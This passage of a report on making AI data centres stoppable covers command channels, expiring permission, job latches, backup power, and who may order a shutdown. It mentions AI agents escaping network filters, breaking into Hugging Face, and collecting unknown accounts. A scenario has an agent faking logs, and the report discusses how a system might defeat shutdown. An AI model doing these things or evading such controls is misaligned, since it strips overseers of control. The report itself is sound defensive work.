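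NASA didn't want to wait for the October reset, so it planned to "shout" a command at the probe while the probe's antenna still pointed the wrong way, and to fall back on the reset if that failed. The antenna in Canberra sent the command, which took 18.5 hours to travel 19.9 billion kilometres. The team learned that it had worked 37 hours after sending it. Data began to return on 4 August, two weeks after the error.

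The automatic reset is a valuable safeguard because it happens on schedule, even if no monitor on board has detected a fault. A data centre could do the same by restoring its command channel's settings from a protected copy every night.

Some network equipment offers a faster version, which restores the old settings within minutes unless the engineer who changed them confirms the change. An engineer who has been cut off by the change cannot confirm it, so the old settings return. The owner should limit this kind of reversal to the command channel's settings, because otherwise it could undo a restriction that somebody had just placed on a model.

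### A satellite that kept transmitting

Voyager 2 harmed no one while it was out of reach, but Intelsat's television satellite Galaxy 15 could have. It stopped responding to commands on 5 April 2010 but kept transmitting at full power. Without control from the ground, it drifted east along the geostationary arc, the ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator where many communications satellites sit. Its signals could interfere with those of several satellites there that used the same frequencies.

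SpaceNews reported that Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to revive the satellite. On 3 May the company tried to force a shutdown by sending stronger signals meant to make the power system malfunction. It had only about 30 minutes because such signals could endanger nearby spacecraft. The attempt failed, and Intelsat had no other specific method ready.

Engineers then expected the satellite to lose its orientation in late July or August, which would turn its solar panels away from the Sun, drain the battery and stop the transmitters. Clark (2010) reports in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* that the satellite kept pointing at Earth until mid-December. The battery drained on 23 December, and the command unit reset "as it was designed to do", in the words of Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*. The satellite began accepting commands soon afterwards.

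The satellite had a reset that restored control, but only a flat battery could trigger it. The rest of the satellite worked well enough to keep the battery charged for 262 days, which prolonged the loss of control. A timer that reset the command unit after a few days of silence might have ended the episode in April. A data centre with excellent automatic repair could have the same problem, because the repairs would keep it running long after people had lost control of it.

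According to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*, Galaxy 15 passed 15 other satellites with minimal interference, and the operational cost to Intelsat was under $1 million. An Intelsat vice president said the cause appeared to be a problem with the firmware (low-level software) in the telemetry and command equipment. Other operators avoided worse problems partly because they could predict the satellite's path weeks in advance and plan manoeuvres around it. People outside a data centre would not be able to predict an uncontrolled AI system's actions this way.

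### The duty to fall silent

Under Article 22 of the international Radio Regulations, set out in ITU's *Space services*, satellites and other space stations must carry devices that can immediately stop their transmissions on remote command when the rules require it. The ITU is the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio. ITU's *Cessation of emissions* (2003), a circular issued that January, warned that designers might not be systematically including these devices.

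A remote off switch is little use if it depends on the part that has failed, as Galaxy 15's owners found. IARU's *Controlling Space Station Transmitters* (2010), guidance from the international union of amateur radio societies, deals with this in more detail. It recommends:

- a separate command receiver with its own frequency, which works while the satellite is transmitting and while other users occupy the main receiver
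- an "off" function that works without the main computer
- a new command from the ground before transmission can resume, even if the power has gone off and come back in the meantime
- enough command stations, placed far enough apart that the same bad weather won't affect them all

Under the guidance, the meaning of "immediate" depends on the service a satellite interferes with. If the service protects human life, the satellite's operators should silence it within minutes at most. For other services, a few hours may be enough. For amateur satellites, the Radio Regulations require national authorities to ensure that enough command stations exist before launch. The owner of an AI site could likewise have the command channel running before starting the first model.

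Some small satellites have no room for a separate receiver. For some of those in low orbit, the IARU accepts a timer that runs independently of the main computer and turns off the transmitter after about one pass over a ground station. Transmission resumes only on a new command.

American rules also provide for timers. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), an order adopted on 22 July, requires stations to be able to stop transmitting by means that ensure "definite cessation of emissions", and lists battery life, timers and ground commands as suitable. It also requires operators to secure satellite commands against unauthorized use. A later notice will set the date the rules take effect.

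"Definite" is a weaker requirement than "immediate". A flat battery did definitely stop Galaxy 15's transmissions, but only after nearly nine months, so a rule for AI sites would also need a deadline.

Intelsat lost control of Galaxy 15 again in August 2022. Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) states that the satellite's transmitting equipment would turn itself off if no command arrived within a certain period, and that it did so on 31 August. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat turns off broadcast payload for wayward Galaxy 15 satellite* gives Intelsat's account, which is that the company turned the equipment off. Either way, the transmissions stopped about two weeks after the loss of control.

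### Permission that runs out

Cassini's software treated an absence of human commands as a fault, but most data centres treat it as normal because it usually means that nothing needs attention. If a fault or an intruder cut off the operators, the jobs would continue and the repair software would help keep them running.

An owner could instead let the site run only while people keep renewing its permission. Unlike a stop command, which has to reach the site to work, this arrangement stops the site when its permission expires, even if the link is broken. An AI system that blocked its operators' messages would gain some hours at most.

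The owner can combine this with a search for a working link, as on Cassini. In the example schedule below, the permission lasts 24 hours, and people renew it every eight hours, at the start of each shift.

| Hours since the last renewal | What the site does |
|---|---|
| 8 | Sounds an alarm and phones the engineer on duty, then the deputy |
| 9 | Restarts the command receiver and switches to the next link, repeating this every hour |
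| 16 | Cuts off the models' outside access and takes no new jobs |
| 24 | Enters safe mode and keeps trying the links |

The main objection is that the site will sometimes stop only because somebody forgot to renew the permission. Suppose people miss 1% of the 1,095 renewals due each year. If the permission lasted only one shift, the site would stop by mistake about 11 times a year. For the 10,000-GPU cluster in the earlier example, which loses $20,000 an hour when idle, 11 stops of eight hours each would cost about $1.75 million. With a 24-hour permission, the site stops only if people miss three renewals in a row, which would happen about once in 900 years if the misses are independent.

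The three renewals won't be fully independent, because a storm that closes the control room or a day-long network failure would prevent all of them. If such an event happens once every five years, the average cost is $32,000 a year, which is modest for a limit on how long the site can run without anyone in control.

For some users, the harm from a false stop can't be measured in money. A false stop at a site that serves a hospital could hurt a patient, so the hospital needs its backup in place before the owner introduces expiring permission. Staff also learn to work around the system when false stops are frequent. Somebody may write a script that sends the renewal automatically, and then the renewal proves only that the script is running.

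The need for people to renew the permission by hand limits how short it can be. If it lasted one hour, they would have to renew it at least 8,760 times a year, and within weeks someone would write a script to do it for them. But a permission that lasts long enough to renew by hand would expire too late to stop a system that can do serious harm in an hour. Expiry is therefore a backstop for when the command channel is lost, and the site still needs a stop command that takes effect immediately.

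The owner can make false stops less disruptive by setting different time limits for different permissions. A model's internet access might expire after 16 hours, as in the table, while a training job with no outside access could run for three days. The limit on internet access matters more for safety, but a false stop is more disruptive when it interrupts the training job.

The countdown has to run on equipment that the cluster's software can't change. Cassini's timer was part of the software on its main computer, which was reasonable for a probe that only had to handle faults. At an AI site, software that could set the timer back could extend its own permission indefinitely. The timer should keep its own time and accept only renewals that people have digitally signed with a key kept away from the site.

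### Facebook loses its own network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's data centres lost their connections to one another and to the internet. Facebook (2021) explained that during routine maintenance, engineers issued a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network that links its computing sites, but the command took down the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug stopped it from doing so.

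A safeguard at Facebook's smaller sites then made the problem worse. These sites answer queries to DNS, the system that turns a web name into the numeric address of a server. If the DNS servers at a site can't reach the main data centres, they treat this as a sign of a bad connection and stop advertising their own addresses to the internet. This is sensible when one site has a bad cable, because queries can go to another site. But with the backbone down, the servers at every site stopped advertising their addresses at once, so the rest of the internet couldn't find them even though they were still working.

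Facebook's engineers could not access the data centres by their usual route, and many of the tools they would have used to investigate stopped working without DNS. The company's out-of-band channel, a path meant to stay available when the main network fails, was also down.

Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings, where its own security slowed them down. The sites are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers needed extra time to activate the procedures that let them in and let them work on the servers.

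Cassini's software responded to a loss of contact by trying more ways to restore it, whereas the rule in Facebook's DNS servers made each site that lost one connection withdraw another. An automatic response to isolation may stop the work, but it should leave every path for commands open.

The outage also shows a risk of expiring permission, another rule that makes a site withdraw when it loses contact. If one office renews the permission for 20 sites, a failure there could stop all 20 on the same day. The owner can reduce this risk by authorizing a second office, in another city and on another network, to renew the permission.

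Restarting many sites at once is also hazardous. Power use at individual Facebook data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have endangered equipment from electrical systems to caches (stores of frequently used data), so engineers brought the load back gradually.

Facebook concluded that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That judgement is fair when delay means lost service, but harder to defend when people need to get in to stop something that is doing harm. The owner of an AI site can avoid much of this conflict between security and quick access by making the site easy to stop and hard to change or restart. Someone who stole a credential that can only stop the site could cause an expensive interruption, but couldn't use the site's computers or steal a model.

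### A separate channel for an AI site

Two channels on separate network cables are not independent if both go through the same login server. The designer has to trace everything a command depends on, from the person who gives it to the equipment that carries it out. The table lists the parts most likely to be shared.

| Shared part | How people could lose the channel | What to provide |
|---|---|---|
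| Network | A bad change disconnects the whole site | A line from another carrier or a satellite link, with its own equipment |
| DNS | Tools can't find the machines | Numeric addresses, stored on engineers' laptops and on paper |
| Login service | The site can't confirm who is giving the order | Physical security keys that the command receiver can check by itself |
| Power | The receiver goes off with the servers | A separate battery |
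| Capacity | Other traffic fills the link | A line reserved for commands and replies |
| Doors | Engineers can't enter the building | Mechanical keys and a guard with a printed list of names |

Many data centres already have what they call an out-of-band network. It connects the baseboard management controllers, small computers inside the servers that can restart a machine or reinstall its software after the main processor has crashed. Repair programs often use this network too, because restarting crashed machines is one of their main jobs. An agent with full rights on it could disconnect the controllers or change their passwords. The network gives human overseers a separate channel only if the repair agents can't alter it.

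The owner can let the agents keep restarting servers and still protect the command channel. An agent would send its request to a small gateway program that could only restart the named server. People's commands would go by a separate route to a receiver outside the cluster, which would control the latch that keeps jobs stopped, the switches that connect the site to the internet, and the power cut-off.

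People using the channel must also be able to see whether a command has worked. If the reply comes from the cluster's own software, a faulty or hostile program could report a stop that hasn't happened. A traffic meter on the outside line and a power meter on the supply give independent evidence. If both meters fail, people should still send the stop command, since it can work even when nobody can see the result.

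Physical access is the last resort, and it is an advantage that data centres have over spacecraft. It helps little if the nearest qualified person is too far away. For example, if an engineer needs 40 minutes to drive to the site, 20 to pass through security and 30 to find and operate the right equipment, the response takes 90 minutes. The owner has to compare that with the time to harm. Someone already on site could skip the drive, and a clearly labelled control near the entrance might save most of the remaining time. Night-shift staff also need the authority to use the control without first phoning headquarters, because the phones may depend on the failed network.

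### Credentials and command software

A separate command channel doesn't help if the repair agents decide who may use it. Barnes and colleagues use the term "control plane" for the part of a system that sets an agent's limits. The control plane should include everything that determines whose commands the site accepts. Agents shouldn't be able to create, change or cancel the credentials people use to oversee them.

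An agent could lock people out without hostile intent. Many sites automatically change passwords and block accounts with unusual activity. An emergency account would probably trigger such a block, because it might go unused for months before somebody logs in at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar network and starts stopping jobs. Security software could easily mistake this for an attack and block the account during the emergency.

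The software should therefore alert people to the login but have no power to block it. Someone could log in with a stolen credential, but if the account can only inspect and stop, the owner can accept this risk more easily than the risk of shutting out the people in charge. Orders that restart jobs or change the repair rules should require a different credential and a second person's approval.

The command software needs the same protection as the credentials, because agents that can install updates on the receiver can change what "stop" does. The receiver's program should be short enough for engineers to read in full, and the site should store it where the agents can't write. Two people should approve each update and install it by a route that the agents don't use. The protection should also cover indirect changes, since an agent that can't modify the receiver might still edit a firewall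 rule in front of it or let the certificate that identifies it expire.

Because of this separation, the agents can't repair the command channel when it breaks. A fixed script on the receiver can handle the simple cases by restarting the program or switching to another link, much as Cassini's software did. Agents can watch the channel from outside and report a fault. People have to do the remaining repairs, and they should work on one link at a time, so that a mistake like the one that turned Voyager 2's antenna away can't close them all.

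## Shutting down a facility built to keep running

A stop order can reach an AI data centre and still fail, because much of the site's software and electrical equipment is designed to restore whatever has stopped. The table lists the five main ways people can carry out the order, from least to most disruptive.

| Action | What could undo it | What makes it last |
|---|---|---|
| Halt model output | Retries, or failover to another copy of the model | A list of stopped jobs that every copy must check before it answers |
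| Stop jobs | Automatic restarts | A check before any job starts, whatever its name |
| Revoke credentials | Automatic renewal, or accounts nobody knows about | A block at the system that issues credentials |
| Disconnect the network | Backup lines, or failover to another site | Switches that only a person can close, and a stop order that applies at every site |
| Cut power | Batteries, flywheels and generators | Breakers locked open between the servers and every supply |

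Each entry in the last column is a latch. The repair software may still report a fault and try to fix it, but nothing restarts until a person releases the latch.

Operators shouldn't always start with the mildest action. If each action took five minutes to carry out and another five to check (illustrative figures), the first four would take 40 minutes before anyone acted on the power supply. If harm could follow within 20 minutes, the operators should disconnect the network first. A cluster's safe mode cuts outside access first for the same reason.

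### Halting model output

Halting output stops a model from producing text or commands without affecting the machines, the saved work or other customers. A large service runs many copies of a model and uses a program to distribute requests among them. If one copy stops answering, that program sends its requests to another, perhaps in a different city, so an operator who turns off copies one at a time may only be shifting the work to the copies still running.

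OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a halt that avoids this problem by checking permission centrally. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research job that uses a model's output, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it stops a job:

1. Other AI models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job.
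2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request.

The job loses all access to model output within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permission checks instead of repeating them for every request. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which matters when many agents are working at once. For example, 1,000 agents that each produce 100 tokens (word fragments) a second would produce another 3.5 million tokens in 35 seconds.

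If Control Room fails, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request that depends on it until the service returns. An AI model therefore couldn't keep itself running by breaking the stop mechanism. But one bug could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, and engineers in a hurry might build a way around the check. The list of stopped jobs also has to survive a restart, as with any stop order.

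By November 2026 Control Room covered all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most capable models, and the company was extending it to other research. It doesn't cover the services the public uses, which have separate arrangements for taking a model down. It also can't stop a copy of a model on somebody else's computers. Because it works by refusing requests for model output, it would not by itself stop an ordinary program that an agent had already started.

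The 35 seconds also leave out the time people take to decide. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it within three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and employees ended it manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert. A 35-second halt ordered when the employee acknowledged the alert would have ended the run almost two and a half hours earlier.

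OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release. They include training without an internet connection and a halt within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary. If monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway, the job stops automatically. Because an automatic stop failed in September, OpenAI also needs someone on duty who will stop the job by hand if the automatic stop fails, without first finding out why.

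### Jobs that come back

Stopping a job also ends its running programs on the cluster. Automatic restarts are the main obstacle to shutting down the facility. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, advertises software that removes unhealthy machines, moves work elsewhere and starts recovery "so jobs stay on track". NVIDIA offers a recovery engine that detects, isolates and resolves disruptions to large training jobs.

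A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, usually records a cancellation differently from a crash, so it can leave the job stopped when a person cancels it in the normal way. But if people stop the job by another route, such as switching off a rack, the scheduler may record only that machines have failed and restart the job on others.

A service can restart even after an operator shuts it down properly. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running services on clusters, keeps a set number of copies running and replaces any that disappear. If that number is eight and an operator kills three copies, Kubernetes starts three more. Setting the number to zero works better, but many companies also run software that compares the live settings with a stored file and corrects any difference. If the file still specifies eight copies, they return, even though both programs are working as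 designed.

The operator could also change the file, but in an emergency nobody should have to remember every program that might restart the service. A latch like the one in a cluster's safe mode solves this, because every machine checks it before starting a job, whichever program makes the request.

The latch also has to work when restart software resubmits the same job under a new ID, so banning the old ID is not enough. Banning the model's saved state would stop the resubmitted job, but it would also stop harmless jobs that use the same model. This is usually acceptable in an emergency, because people can release the harmless jobs one by one afterwards.

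### Accounts and network lines

Revoking credentials takes away the passwords, keys and tokens that let a model use tools or log in to other systems. It is useful when the harm comes from that access, and the model can continue harmless work in the meantime. But many sites automatically replace credentials that have expired or stopped working, because such credentials are a common cause of service failures. The operator should therefore block the model's identity at the system that issues credentials before cancelling its existing ones. Otherwise, the model could get a new token between the two steps.

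Even then, access may not end at once. Some tokens work until they expire because the systems that accept them don't check back with the issuer. If a token lasts an hour and somebody revokes the account at noon, the model may keep its access until almost one o'clock. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but make the site depend more on automatic renewal.

People also can't revoke credentials and accounts they don't know about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, notes that AI agents have already acquired and used some without their operators' knowledge. An agent with permission to create accounts may need only one that people have missed to keep its access. Cutting the network connection is more reliable because it blocks known and unknown accounts alike.

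A single site can be easy to disconnect. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND: "You literally unplug a cable." But a large site has several lines from different carriers, and its routers are designed to move traffic to another line when one fails, so cutting two of three may only slow the connection. The operator has to disconnect every line except the separate command channel, using switches that the site's software can't turn back on.

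Disconnecting a site can also start the same model somewhere else. When a service runs in several data centres, a program outside the site checks whether each one is responding. If one stops responding, the program marks it as failed and sends its work to the others, which may start extra copies of the model to handle the load. The operator should set the stop order at every site before disconnecting the first one.

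A cluster disconnected from the network is still running. It can't attack distant computers, but it may still control the cooling or power equipment in its own building, and it can keep working on whatever it has stored. If people can't trust the software to stop, they have to cut the electricity.

### What happened when Virginia's data centres left the grid

Data centres are designed to withstand disconnection from the grid, which is the obvious way to cut off their electricity. Several events in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, show how they respond.

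On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed, and repeated reconnections caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand as a result, all of it from data centres, according to NERC. The data centres' own protection systems had switched them to backup power without any utility disconnecting them.

Each dip briefly cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. Batteries can cover such a short gap, and many data centres return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Others have controls that count the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the controls treat the grid as unreliable, switch the site to backup power and keep it there until a person reconnects it.

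The first three dips lasted only 166 milliseconds in total. When the third came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts disconnected from the grid and stayed disconnected for hours.

The counting scheme is itself a latch, since only a person can return the site to the grid, so data centre designers already know how to build one. But this latch keeps the computers running on the site's own power supply, and cutting the grid connection to stop a dangerous model would trigger the same protection.

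A larger event followed two years later. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power. The loss of demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to leave the grid. The two losses add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM puts the event at about 3,800, close to the 3,779-megawatt fall it measured in its total load.

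That was 3.8% of all the electricity PJM was supplying, and grid operators had no warning. They brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine of the 30 minutes allowed, and the grid had no major reliability problem. But the second wave matters to anyone planning to cut off data centres deliberately, because disconnecting one group can disturb the voltage enough to push others onto backup power, including sites that nobody wanted to stop.

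Six days before the event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for large computing loads. NERC must submit the first phase by 31 December 2026. Minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance should follow in 2027. These requirements would make accidental disconnections rarer, but a site would still have its batteries and generators if a utility deliberately disconnected it.

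### How long backup power lasts

A data centre usually has several layers of backup power, and each covers the time that the next one needs to start.

| Supply | How it takes over | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Electronics switch to them at once. A central unit may supply 2–5 megawatts, a small one in a rack 3–4 kilowatts. | Usually long enough to start a generator |
| Flywheel with a diesel engine | A heavy spinning wheel drives a generator while a clutch connects the engine. | The wheel lasts until the engine takes over |
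| Diesel generators | They start after the grid fails and supply the equipment through the battery system. | Until the fuel runs out |
| On-site power plant | It may supply the site all the time, with or without a grid connection. | Until its fuel supply stops |

A flywheel system normally stays on its engine until someone transfers it back to the grid by hand. A site with its own gas-fired plant may have no grid connection for the utility to cut. Anyone who wants to stop such a site has to close the gas valve or shut down the plant.

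Batteries can last much longer than a generator takes to start. *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control* (Horn, 2026) describes a failure at a New York telephone building on 17 September 1991. At about 10:10 a.m., during a routine switch to generator power, the equipment that supplied the telephone lines and charged their batteries tripped. The batteries took over and held the voltage steady for more than six hours, which hid the fault. When they ran flat at 4:40 p.m., controllers at New York's airports lost their radar feeds and main radios, and airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights.

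The same delay could keep someone trying to stop a site from knowing whether the power cut had worked. An hour after the utility opened its breaker, the computers would still be running normally on batteries, and people outside might not know whether the batteries would last another minute or another five hours.

A site with diesel generators can keep running after it loses grid power until its fuel runs out. For example, a 100-megawatt site whose generators burn a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour would use 25,000 litres an hour at full load, so 600,000 litres of diesel would last 24 hours.

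The delay grows if the site uses less power. A finished model can run on a small part of the cluster, so software could turn off all but five megawatts of equipment, and the same fuel would last 20 days. One 30,000-litre delivery would add 72 minutes at full load and a full day at five megawatts. Generators burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour at low load, but including that in these figures wouldn't change the conclusion much.

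The software wouldn't need any hostile purpose to save fuel during a power cut. Doing so is sensible, and an owner might well ask an AI agent to manage it. Anyone who plans to shut down a site by cutting its grid power therefore also has to stop fuel deliveries and find out how far the site can reduce its consumption. Even then, the shutdown will take hours or days, while the model may need only minutes to do harm.

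### Cutting every supply at once

An emergency power-off works faster because its breakers disconnect the servers from the backup supplies as well as the grid. The batteries may still be full and the generators may still start, but their electricity can't reach the servers. These controls exist mainly to protect people from fire and electric shock. Whoever designs the oversight of an AI site should therefore check what each control disconnects, since a button that covers only one computer room won't stop a copy of the AI running in the next.

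Small batteries inside the racks are easy to miss. If the emergency breaker is upstream of them, the servers will keep running until those batteries are empty, so the emergency shutdown must disconnect the batteries too. The shutdown button should have its own wiring to the breakers, because a fault or an attack in the building's management software could block a message sent through it.

Restoring power can undo the stop. Owners often configure servers to restart when electricity returns, which is useful after an ordinary power cut. If somebody resets the breakers to turn the lights back on, the servers may start, reconnect to the scheduler and resume the job. The breakers should stay locked open until an authorised person releases them, and each server should check the job latch before it starts work.

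An abrupt stop has costs:

- The cluster loses everything in working memory, including evidence of what the model was doing.
- A database may lose its latest changes or have to repair a half-finished one before anyone can use it.
- Every other customer on the same equipment loses service without warning.
- If the control also turns off the cooling, any equipment left on another supply may overheat.
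- A very large site that stops drawing power all at once disturbs the grid, as the Virginia data centres did.

Lost training work is often the smallest of these costs. If the 10,000-GPU cluster in the earlier examples saves its state every 30 minutes, a sudden stop wastes at most $10,000 of GPU time, half the cost of leaving the cluster idle for an hour.

Operators can avoid most of the other damage if they have a few minutes. They can stop the jobs first, so that power consumption falls in steps, then copy the logs elsewhere and open the breakers one hall at a time. The cooling pumps and the command receiver should have a separate power supply so that operators can keep them on. If a site is actively doing harm, operators should accept the damage and cut everything at once.

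### Who may give the order

A site's owner can take any of these actions on its own property without asking a court. The legal problem begins when the owner won't or can't act, or controls only part of what has to stop. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible actions in the United States as a six-rung ladder and list who would have to act at each rung.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
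|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it does, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network or revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has access that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
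| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6 | Disconnect the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The ladder distinguishes deciding on a shutdown from being able to carry it out. In one of the paper's scenarios, a mid-sized company licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments. It gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

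The developer of the original model can't turn the agent off, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or the machines. The company that runs the agent doesn't know all the accounts the agent has created. The data centre's operator could stop the agent by shutting off the rented machines, but would have to believe a stranger's warning even though the customer is paying. The operator might reasonably ask for a court order first.

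On the paper's reading of American law, the courts are the realistic route when private companies won't act. If officials decided tomorrow to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". The reason, as summarised in Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), is that power grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because something inside it threatens people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI system could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

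The paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines, where people would still expect the government to follow the law. It sets aside threats to civilisation because officials might then ignore legal obstacles. In the moderate case, lawyers arguing over who has the authority to shut the system down could delay the shutdown longer than the batteries would.

The paper also warns that failures on the upper rungs may not be independent. A capable system might persuade the people in charge not to act, take over the computers that would carry out the order, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody sees a problem, and it would have reason to try all three. A plan that relies on the next rung whenever one fails could therefore fail all at once.

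*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, says that every mechanism for stopping an AI system has an "intervention owner", who has the technical control to use it. That owner may have nothing to do with the AI. An internet carrier can block an address without knowing which model is using it, and a landlord can cut power to a tenant's computers.

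An official who wants to stop a system must therefore know where the harm comes from, what the least disruptive way to end it is, and who controls the means of doing so. The official also needs the owner's contact details and a way to verify that the action worked. Most of this takes time to find out during an emergency but can be listed beforehand. For each site, the list might name the building's night manager, every network carrier, the fuel supplier and the utility, with recently tested phone numbers.

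### Bills, an executive order and a refusal

Lawmakers have concentrated on who should be able to order a shutdown. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Hall, the bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. According to Stan, it would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use that ability. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

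Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave the kill switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. On 12 November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described mandatory kill switches in the United States as a recent proposal from policymakers.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that requires officials to move forward with a kill switch for frontier models and test it regularly. Regular testing is valuable because an untested switch may fail when people need it. But the order does not itself create a switch, so its value depends on what officials go on to require and of whom.

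Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals deal with who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision. A duty on developers would help with models they run themselves, but it wouldn't solve the case of the adapted hacking agent, which its developer doesn't control. For that, the law would also have to cover the company that runs the agent and the data centre that houses it.

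Britain's government has rejected new emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Kelly (2026) reported on 7 September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that members of the House of Lords wanted these powers. Four days later the Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. The main objection was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if people could still use it, or build another like it, elsewhere, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a Slashdot post relaying a BBC report.

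### The case against fast shutdown powers

The British objection is strong against a national switch, because an attacker abroad can use a model abroad to attack a British hospital, and no order given in London would stop it. Vermeer calls a worldwide shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". Running a model takes far fewer computers than training it, so a finished model can run at many more sites than could have trained it, including small, unmonitored ones. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to new machines faster than people can find it and issue an order.

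The objection is weaker when the dangerous system is in a known building. Stopping it there would at least end the harm from that copy, which might be the only one. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. A country can't turn off all AI, but the owner of a data centre still needs to be able to turn off its own.

Powers to act quickly can also do harm. Cutting power to a shared site stops every customer's work, and some of those customers may be hospitals. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to weigh this damage, which is greater when the action is broader. Officials would also have to decide with incomplete information. If a monitor wrongly reported a dangerous model at a large site, a quick order could needlessly hurt people and disturb the grid, while a slower process might catch the mistake.

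Attackers could also take control of a remote switch. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall a much faster version of expiring permission, in which every data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities once a minute. Software would have to send the messages, since no person could keep up. Anyone who blocked them, or broke into the computer that sent them, could shut down every chip that relied on them. The chips would also stop if that computer failed.

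Officials could also abuse this power by calling a rival's or critic's service dangerous and having it shut down before a judge heard the case. Requiring a judge's approval first would prevent this, but the courts are too slow. A better rule would let officials order a narrow stop immediately, such as halting one model's output at one company, and require a judge to review it within a day or two. Cutting power to a shared site would need stronger evidence or a second authority's agreement, unless lives were at immediate risk.

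Companies may also hesitate to use a switch they already have. Vermeer says their incentives don't favour using one, because a shutdown costs money and gives competitors an advantage. An owner who fears a lawsuit from customers has another reason to wait. Contracts can reduce this fear by stating that the owner may stop the service in an emergency and will not owe damages for a stop made in good faith. A government that wants quick voluntary action might offer similar protection in law.

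Emergency orders should also expire, so that they don't become permanent because nobody remembered to end them. But the expiry should only allow a restart and never cause one. If a cluster's software automatically resumed a job when the order ended, the job might start again with the original fault still in place and nobody watching.

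## Keeping people informed and able to take over

People can order a stop only if they notice that something is wrong, and they can run the site afterwards only if they still know how. Good automatic repair makes both harder because it hides most symptoms of a fault and takes away the everyday jobs from which engineers learn how the equipment behaves.

### What the machine has to report

JPL's 1995 guide lists what a spacecraft should include in its live data stream so that people can work out what has gone wrong. The right-hand column suggests what people at an AI data centre would learn from each item.

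| Item on JPL's list | What it would tell people at a data centre |
|---|---|
| Current configuration and operating status | Which machines, network lines and power supplies are in use |
| Which protections are enabled | Whether a person or a program has turned off a monitor or a repair |
| Which responses are active, and whether one has started | What the repair software is changing |
| The output of every monitor, even a disabled one | What the software would have reacted to |
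| Running counts of faults, where appropriate | Whether a fault is becoming more common |
| How close each monitor has come to reporting a fault (a goal, not a requirement) | Which safety margins are shrinking |

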